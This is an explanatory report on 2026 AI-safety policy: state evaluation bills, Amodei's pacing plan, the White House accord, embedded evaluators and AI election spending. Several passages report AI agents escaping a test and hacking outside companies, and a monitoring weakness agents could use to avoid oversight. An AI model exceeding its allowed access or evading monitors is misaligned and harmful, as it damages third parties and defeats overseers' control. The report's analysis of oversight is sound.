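Evaluators would get access to the lab's most capable models and to unredacted copies of its published documents. The lab would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. To protect its secrets, it could make them read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, which Ryan (2026) defines in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* as the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. They would also judge how far the models could automate AI research, and say whether they disagreed with anything in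 the lab's own report.

The developer would choose its evaluators and usually pay them, which gives evaluators who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Under the amendment, payment could not depend on the results, and each evaluator would have to tell the attorney general about its funding and other recent work for the company. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, and would look for public or pooled money to replace the developers' fees. Pooled money would help most, because a ban on results-based pay would still leave evaluators hoping for the developer's next contract.

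If an evaluator concluded that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the lab could still sell the model. The evaluator would publish a version of its report within 30 days of delivering it, and the lab would have to link to the published version. The attorney general could sue a developer for violating the law, but Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) quotes one expert who wanted to give a government official that power and noted that none of the state bills did so.

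| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | "Large frontier developers" | Nobody |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer, though public or pooled money may pay | Any developer that wants an assessment |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the law and the developer's own plan | Compliance, and separately the danger of the models | Compliance with state law |
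| How often | Yearly, from 2028 | Compliance yearly and models at least every 120 days, from 2027 | When the developer chooses |
| After a bad finding | Redacted report published and sent to state officials | Redacted report published; no power to stop a model | No effect on the right to release a model |
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Supported | Opposed; prefers the Illinois rule | Unclear |
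| Google | Unclear | Opposed | Unclear |

### What the companies said

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. A few days before the Senate vote, Beauclarine Thomas, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told GBH that Illinois had just signed "the strongest AI safety bill". Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of the Illinois bill.

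OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the Massachusetts bill, and to its main sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, on 18 and 19 August. It asked them to copy Illinois, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting in the newsletter Shopifreaks. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that an Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

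OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay models that could protect people against cyberattacks. This is a serious concern if defenders need those models quickly, but the amendment doesn't make a lab wait for an evaluator before releasing one. Any delay would have to be indirect, for example because safety staff were busy answering evaluators' questions. 高 reported a similar complaint from David Sacks, who says government testing would leave models waiting in line as if at the Department of Motor Vehicles. That complaint applies to laws under which a developer needs approval, which Massachusetts would not require.

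Google's reasons for opposing the bill are less well documented. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* lists Google and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and safety groups as supporters.

Anthropic also campaigned for this kind of law. It sponsored a poll, released the week of the Senate vote, in which 65 percent of Massachusetts residents said they were more worried about AI's dangers than excited about its benefits. Only 16 percent said the reverse, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). Most voters also wanted the state to lead on safety standards instead of waiting for others. General worry about AI is weak evidence of whether people would prefer evaluations every four months or every twelve.

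In October Finegold said at an Axios event that AI rules should be a federal priority but that states should step in. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) includes a photograph of him speaking there on a stage that carried Anthropic's logo. Sacks cites this sort of activity as evidence of regulatory capture, saying Anthropic has built a network of like-minded organisations to promote its preferred rules in the states and in Washington. The campaigning is real, but the Massachusetts rules would burden Anthropic in the same way as OpenAI, so they are a poor example of a company seeking rules that constrain only its rivals.

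### Checking a lab every four months or every twelve

Suppose a lab releases models A, B, C and D on the first day of January, April, July and October, and each replaces the one before. Evaluators examine the newest model at the end of April, August and December. They examine B one month after its release, C after two months and D after three, but they miss A because B has already replaced it. If they come only at the end of December, they examine D and miss the other three.

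Suppose B is the first model that can give serious help with making a virus. On the four-month schedule, evaluators examine it 30 days after release. If they take a month to write their report and another to publish it, the public learns of the danger at the end of June, just before C comes out. On the yearly schedule, no outside evaluator looks until B has been gone for six months. C and D have probably inherited the ability by then, so the December check may well find it, but customers will have had access to that ability for nine months.

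The main argument against an annual check is that AI models change too quickly for it. Scott Wisor, an advocate at the Secure AI Project, says that model capabilities double every four months, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. If he is right, they grow eightfold between yearly checks, though this figure is only a rough guide because "capability" has no agreed unit. The speed of change also weakens Fowler's comparison with a car inspection, since a car changes little in a year, while the lab in the example has replaced its model four times.

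The argument is weaker against the law Illinois passed. A compliance auditor who arrives in December can read the records for all four models and discover that the lab skipped a promised test on model A. This comes too late to protect anyone who used model A, but it may stop the lab from skipping the test again. Frequent visits matter much more for judging a model than for checking paperwork, so the dispute over timing is partly about which of the two outsiders should do.

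Evaluations every four months have a weakness too, because the schedule isn't tied to when a lab releases its models. An evaluation before every major release would have caught A as well. But it would also make OpenAI's warning about delays much stronger, because the lab would have to wait for the evaluation before each release.

### OpenAI's national standard

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism". The plan is for large states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar safety laws, which would become the standard in practice because developers operate everywhere. Congress would then adopt that standard for the whole country. In 2024 OpenAI told California to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, so the new strategy gives states a much larger role, at least until Congress acts.

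The first stage had largely worked by July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". Levi and colleagues, writing for another firm, say the Illinois law adds to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly true, since the laws share most of their structure but differ in details.

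OpenAI objects to a patchwork of state laws, arguing that each new variation takes up developers' time without making anyone safer. Inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion", Fowler said. A Massachusetts law would also affect a model's users in Ohio, because a lab would be unlikely to build a separate model for Massachusetts, so one state's legislators could impose their choice on other states.

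But OpenAI already accepts some inconsistency between states. The Illinois bill gave developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents, according to Developments Today, while California allows 15 days. A lab could satisfy both by reporting to both states within 72 hours. Illinois also added audits, which California and New York do not require, and OpenAI supported the bill anyway. The company can fairly say that a yearly audit can be added to the existing rules, whereas Massachusetts would add a new kind of inspection and a new public report. That is an argument about burden rather than confusion, though, because a lab would know exactly what Massachusetts required.

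Anthropic also wants a national standard but would let states keep raising theirs in the meantime, so that Illinois could go further than California, and Massachusetts further than Illinois. OpenAI would have Massachusetts match the Illinois rule, which would make Congress more likely to start from that rule. If even one state required evaluations every four months, that would weaken OpenAI's claim that the states had settled on yearly audits.

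### Unfinished in Boston

By mid-November the Massachusetts proposal had not become law. According to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), the economic development bill was still before a six-member conference committee, which negotiates a single text for the House and Senate. The committee could drop the audit rules and keep the rest of the bill. Governor Maura Healey, who was trying to attract AI companies to the state, had not included the audit rules in her own version.

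The legislature had 13 bills stuck in such negotiations, and House majority leader Michael Moran did not expect it to finish them all (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Any that fail to reach Healey by 5 January 2027 will expire, and their supporters will have to start again in the new session.

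## The call to slow development and the White House accord

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set standards for advanced AI. Three months later Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on safety controls. Some signatories had not supported slowing down, but they could sign because the accord does not limit the speed of development.

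### The employees' letter and two resignations

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and others have had similar incidents, which Amodei describes as less severe.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's count. The signatories included chief executives and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

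That is about eleven times as many people as signed the laboratory employees' statement for SB 1047 in 2024, but they asked for less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools might include a way to check from outside whether a data centre is training a new model.

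OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request should be uncontroversial, because if companies and governments wait until they need to slow down, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Someone who thinks today's models are safe can accept that argument, which may be why so many people signed.

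Altman was moving in the same direction. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally", and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. He said this six weeks before Amodei's essay, so his support in September was not just a response to a rival.

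In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so leaving probably cost him money. Another researcher, Josh Engels, also resigned. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei published his essay.

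### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If one model helps researchers finish the next in eight months, and that model helps them finish another in four, safety teams have half as long to study each new model while the models become harder to understand.

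His second reason was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a personal worry, not a calculation.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults researchers need to study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Developers would use the time to improve their operations, examine how models work internally, test them for longer and train them to behave as intended.

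Pacing would not require anyone to stop training models. If a lab could release a model in March but its safety team and outside evaluators needed until June, the lab would wait until June. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation ongoing access like that of its own employees. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
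2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and look for ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The other two steps depend on the evaluators, because a company that promises to slow down needs a way to prove to its competitors that it is doing so. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his call for companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, since laws take time.

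### Who agreed, and to what

Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That was the only one of the three steps he committed OpenAI to. Hassabis and Nadella gave only general support.

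Musk's statement that "Dario is right" did not commit xAI to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman fully endorsed the plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a new model but do little about recursive self-improvement, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

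Zuckerberg had doubts about coordination, while Huang and Sacks had doubts about new rules. If Yann LeCun is right to dismiss the danger of extinction, the case for delay is much weaker, though cyberattacks by badly controlled agents would still be a reason for caution.

Trump refused outright. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

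How much a slowdown would help China depends on how far behind it is. American labs can take an extra six months and stay ahead if they lead by a year, but could fall behind if they lead by only three months. Amodei thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead, provided it also restricts chips and stops Chinese labs from copying its models. Mowshowitz estimates a larger American lead than Amodei does. Slower progress in America might also slow Chinese labs that learn from American models, though it would not slow their own research.

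### Why a company might refuse to slow alone

Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the table, Alder and Birch, the hypothetical labs from the Ohio example, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number combines a lab's profits with its safety from a disaster, and higher is better. Alder's result comes first.

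| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs slow down, they keep their customers and face less danger, so each scores 3. If only Birch slows down, Alder takes Birch's customers and scores 4, so Alder does better by racing. Alder also does better by racing if Birch races, because it scores 1 instead of 0. Birch faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although both would prefer to score 3.

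A law can change the result by fining any lab that races. If the fine is 2 points, racing gives Alder 2 if Birch slows and −1 if Birch races, while slowing still gives it 3 or 0. Slowing is then the better choice whatever Birch does. This is the basic argument for binding rules, and it holds even if both labs are honest and care about safety.

But the companies may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose Alder believes that racing could cause a disaster even if Birch slows down, and so scores racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then slow if it expected Birch to slow, and race only if it expected Birch to race. If Birch thinks the same way, each lab needs only good evidence that the other has slowed, not the threat of a fine. Embedded evaluators could provide that evidence. Altman's and Amodei's public statements about the danger suggest that they see the choice this way, though they might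 choose differently with billions of dollars at stake.

Verification between Alder and Birch would not stop a third lab, such as Meta or a Chinese lab, from racing. The two could then slow down and lose customers without making the world much safer. The second and third steps of Amodei's plan are therefore more important than the first, and much harder.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes tying pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. Labs would agree in advance which results should trigger a pause, so they would not have to negotiate whenever somebody became worried, but they would still have to trust one another's tests.

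### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law even if their motives are good. US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel limiting supply. If two AI companies agree not to release new models before June, a hospital that would have bought a better model in March has to wait and may pay more for the old one. The hospital could sue the companies for three times its losses.

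Saying that the agreement protects the public might not help defend it against an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress based the law on the assumption that competition serves the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

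Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over whether they needed a government waiver to coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Amodei thought some agreements needed government support, while Altman saw no need to wait for it.

Both can be right about different agreements. Labs can probably share test methods, report incidents to one another and each admit outside evaluators without much legal risk. Agreements to limit computing power or share a release date are much riskier, and they would slow development most directly. If Congress set the limits, most of the antitrust problem would disappear because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

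### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Nadella and other executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nadella had spoken in favour of pacing, while Huang had opposed new rules, so a signature is poor evidence of an executive's view on slowing development.

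The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- They will monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
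- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

They also promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a statement that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. If a company releases a model after the auditor it hired finds that its controls do not work, the company's own board committee is supposed to step in. If the committee does nothing, the accord gives no outside body the power to act. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

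Opponents of slowing down could easily accept these terms, because a company can carry out all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it likes. Each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had said he wanted and avoids any limit set jointly with rivals. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so duties on those who build and release models affect it little. Trump obtained safety promises without passing a law or conceding that America should slow down. At the signing event he repeated his slogan about winning, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence".

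The safety-minded camp also gained something from the accord. Outside evaluators were the first step of Amodei's plan, and he wrote in November that the accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. The two sides wanted evaluators for different reasons, and the accord does not settle the difference. Amodei sees them as a way to verify that companies have slowed down. The administration and some in the industry have promoted them as a way to make AI safe without slowing it down, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

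### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge

Besides its September pause, OpenAI had stopped model training after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic delayed its next frontier model. Both companies made real sacrifices without any guarantee that their rivals would do the same. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, it would have been irrational for either company to slow down.

The labs most likely paused because carrying on also had drawbacks. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company faces lawsuits, angry customers and the chance of a worse accident, so racing is no longer worth 4 points to it. Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause. The pauses show that a lab will stop for a while to deal with its own problems, but they are weaker evidence that it would hold back for a year when its models seemed to be working well.

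Anthropic itself dropped a stronger promise in February 2026, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change fits the payoff table, since a company loses the most by pausing alone when a rival is close behind. Anthropic called for slower development in September, seven months after making its own restraint depend on the race. Amodei can fairly reply that this is why he wants rules for everyone. In his November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", according to Mowshowitz. But the retreat gives outsiders a good reason not to rely on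 Anthropic's newer voluntary commitments, which it could withdraw in the same way.

### The evaluators arrive

Outside researchers were working at OpenAI before Altman made his pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this, CNA reported.

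OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but readers of the summary cannot judge how serious the remaining problems are.

A separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach had a different weakness. Its three researchers spent six days on site in total and had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

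After the September pledges, the companies and evaluators had to agree on who could see and publish what. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One principle was that companies should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers often wait like this so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw, but it also means the public is warned later. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

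CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported Anthropic's terms on 15 October. OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines these announcements with details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

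| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
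| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Six staff for four months; selected models and approved employees | Public reports; may explain the limits of its work |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and researchers | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
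| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised, though it excludes the model's architecture. Both companies choose their own evaluators, which creates the same conflict of interest as the Massachusetts proposal.

OpenAI's arrangements fall further short of Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).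 This requirement might lead an engineer who knew a colleague had skipped a test to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has also let Apollo explain publicly what Apollo could not examine, so readers are less likely to mistake a narrow check for a full one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's public pledge. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning that pledge. The accord requires an outside evaluator but not employee-like access, so OpenAI could plausibly keep its promise to Trump without fulfilling Altman's pledge.

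These events partly fit Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Altman copied Anthropic's pledge at once, but OpenAI has not copied all of its terms. OpenAI was under pressure when it named its assessors, though Mowshowitz says no one was forcing it to admit them. That week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, ITPro reported.

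It is less clear how far Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have gone in meeting the accord's terms. Talks on a standards body could eventually make the companies' arrangements more alike. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, and the accord's signatories had promised to write standards together. In November, however, OpenAI told NPR that there were still no standards for embedded evaluations. Each company was therefore still negotiating its own terms with its evaluators.

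## Rival election spending in the 2026 midterms

Executives and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund opposing sides of a campaign over AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, supported candidates who favour a single set of light federal rules over separate state laws. Its rival, Public First, supported candidates who want stricter rules. The two networks spent far more on one House primary in New York than on any other race, and the candidate they fought over lost.

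### How the networks work

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which backs friendly candidates in both parties and attacks hostile ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of writer Molly White's election-money tracker, describes the group's structure. The lead super PAC raises most of the money. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones, so a Democrat who checks who paid for an ad finds a committee that backs Democrats. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, started advertising only in mid-October 2026.

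The network also runs issue advertising through Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may keep its donors secret but may not make election campaigning its main activity. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI had used TikTok and Instagram influencers to spread its message without disclosing that they were advertising, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry.

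Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties. All three belong to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) like Build American AI.

The advertisements often did not mention AI. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Leading the Future's first advertisement for the Texas Republican Chris Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only "American technology investment". Fortune found that AI and crypto committees in the Illinois primaries mostly promised Democratic voters a fight against Trump. A victory for one of these candidates is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of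 AI rules.

### Who paid

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $50 million of the network's money as corporate. That matches the total from Andreessen and Horowitz, but White's tracker lists their gifts as personal. The distinction between corporate and personal gifts matters more for OpenAI, because the tracker lists no large gift from the company itself, only the Brockmans' $25 million. OpenAI could have given to Build American AI without the public knowing, but there is no evidence that it did.

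Leading the Future claims to have raised much more than its filings show. In April 2026 it said it had raised $125 million, when it and its affiliates had disclosed $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. By late November the disclosed total was $80.8 million. The undisclosed money may consist of pledges and gifts to the nonprofit.

Brockman backed out of his pledge to give another $25 million. He did so in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit attributes his decision to "massive pushback" from OpenAI employees after the New York race. Conway said in mid-October that he would not donate again. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super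 PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave money as a company. It donated $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. It did not mention this restriction when it announced the first gift, and news organisations assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. The company corrected them in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Until then, Public First had benefited from looking better funded for elections than it was.

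The restriction is real, but the gifts could still have allowed more election spending. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep its election spending below half of its total. If such a group raised only $30 million, all from donors who wanted it spent on campaigns, it could not spend the full amount that way. If a company then gave it $40 million for public education, it could, because the $30 million would be only 43 percent of its total spending. The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which may count as education because it asked viewers to call him rather than vote for him.

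Dario Amodei's personal donation came without such limits. In May he gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million in total, including $400,000 from the safety researcher Jan Leike. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that some OpenAI and Google employees also gave to Public First.

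Much of Public First's election money comes from undisclosed donors. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and it does not have to say who supplied it. On 30 June it announced that it had raised over $80 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but this seems to count Anthropic's July gift, which came after that total was announced. With the gift, the total would have been at least $100 million and Anthropic's share at most 40 percent.

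Meta wants much the same thing from the states as Leading the Future does, but it set up its own committees and kept control of its money. The first to attract attention, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to stop states from regulating AI. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* lists three more (Forge the Future, Making Our Tomorrow, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California) and puts their combined funds at over $65 million. They had spent little of it by June, when *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* attributed $1.9 million of spending on candidates to Meta and $26.3 million to Leading the Future.

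### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of frontier models. In 2025 he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. He was far behind the leaders in a crowded Democratic field when Leading the Future made him its first target that November, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The attack made him better known, and he used it in his campaign, telling Weigel, "They sound terrified that I will stand up to them."

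Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, began advertising against Bores in December. Leading the Future (2025) said at the time that Congress needed members who "don't play ideological games" with the country's economy and security. As the primary approached, Jobs and Democracy PAC responded with advertisements for Bores, and both networks ended up spending far more on his race than on anything else. Filings show $8.2 million spent against him and $13.2 million for him. Bloomberg puts Public First's spending at $15 million, which probably includes costs beyond the direct spending in the filings.

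Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. There is no good evidence that the $8 million Leading the Future spent beat him, since Public First spent considerably more on his side, and he may have lost for local reasons unrelated to either network. Even if the spending did keep Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, out of Congress, Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and may vote much as Bores would have.

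The attack on Bores may also have been aimed at other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. A state legislator who read about the $8 million of hostile advertising might decide to work on housing instead, but she would also read that a rival network had spent $15 million defending Bores. In an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode, Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and claimed that his network's pressure had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

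He had a motive to describe it that way, but some later events support him. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its organisers attributed this to anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation. Brockman changed his mind later.

### Wiener, Rutinel, Foushee and South Carolina

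Two candidates who wrote state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In Colorado's 8th district, Manny Rutinel defeated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, by a sizable margin. Rutinel made his work on state AI law central to his campaign, so his race is a better test of the issue than most. But he had other backers, including a committee tied to crypto executive Chris Larsen, and he was a Democrat challenging a Republican in a very good year for Democrats.

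Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million to support her in a March primary against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Bloomberg says that she won narrowly, while Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* says that she "sailed" to victory. If Bloomberg is right, this is one of the few races that Public First's money could plausibly have decided.

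Leading the Future spent more that autumn on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whom Trump had handpicked for the race, than on any other candidate. Through American Mission and Building the Future, it spent $4.8 million on her, mostly in the final weeks, after her seat, which had looked safe, came into doubt. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised more protection for children online. Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Andrews will be the first Democrat to represent South Carolina in the Senate in more than two decades.

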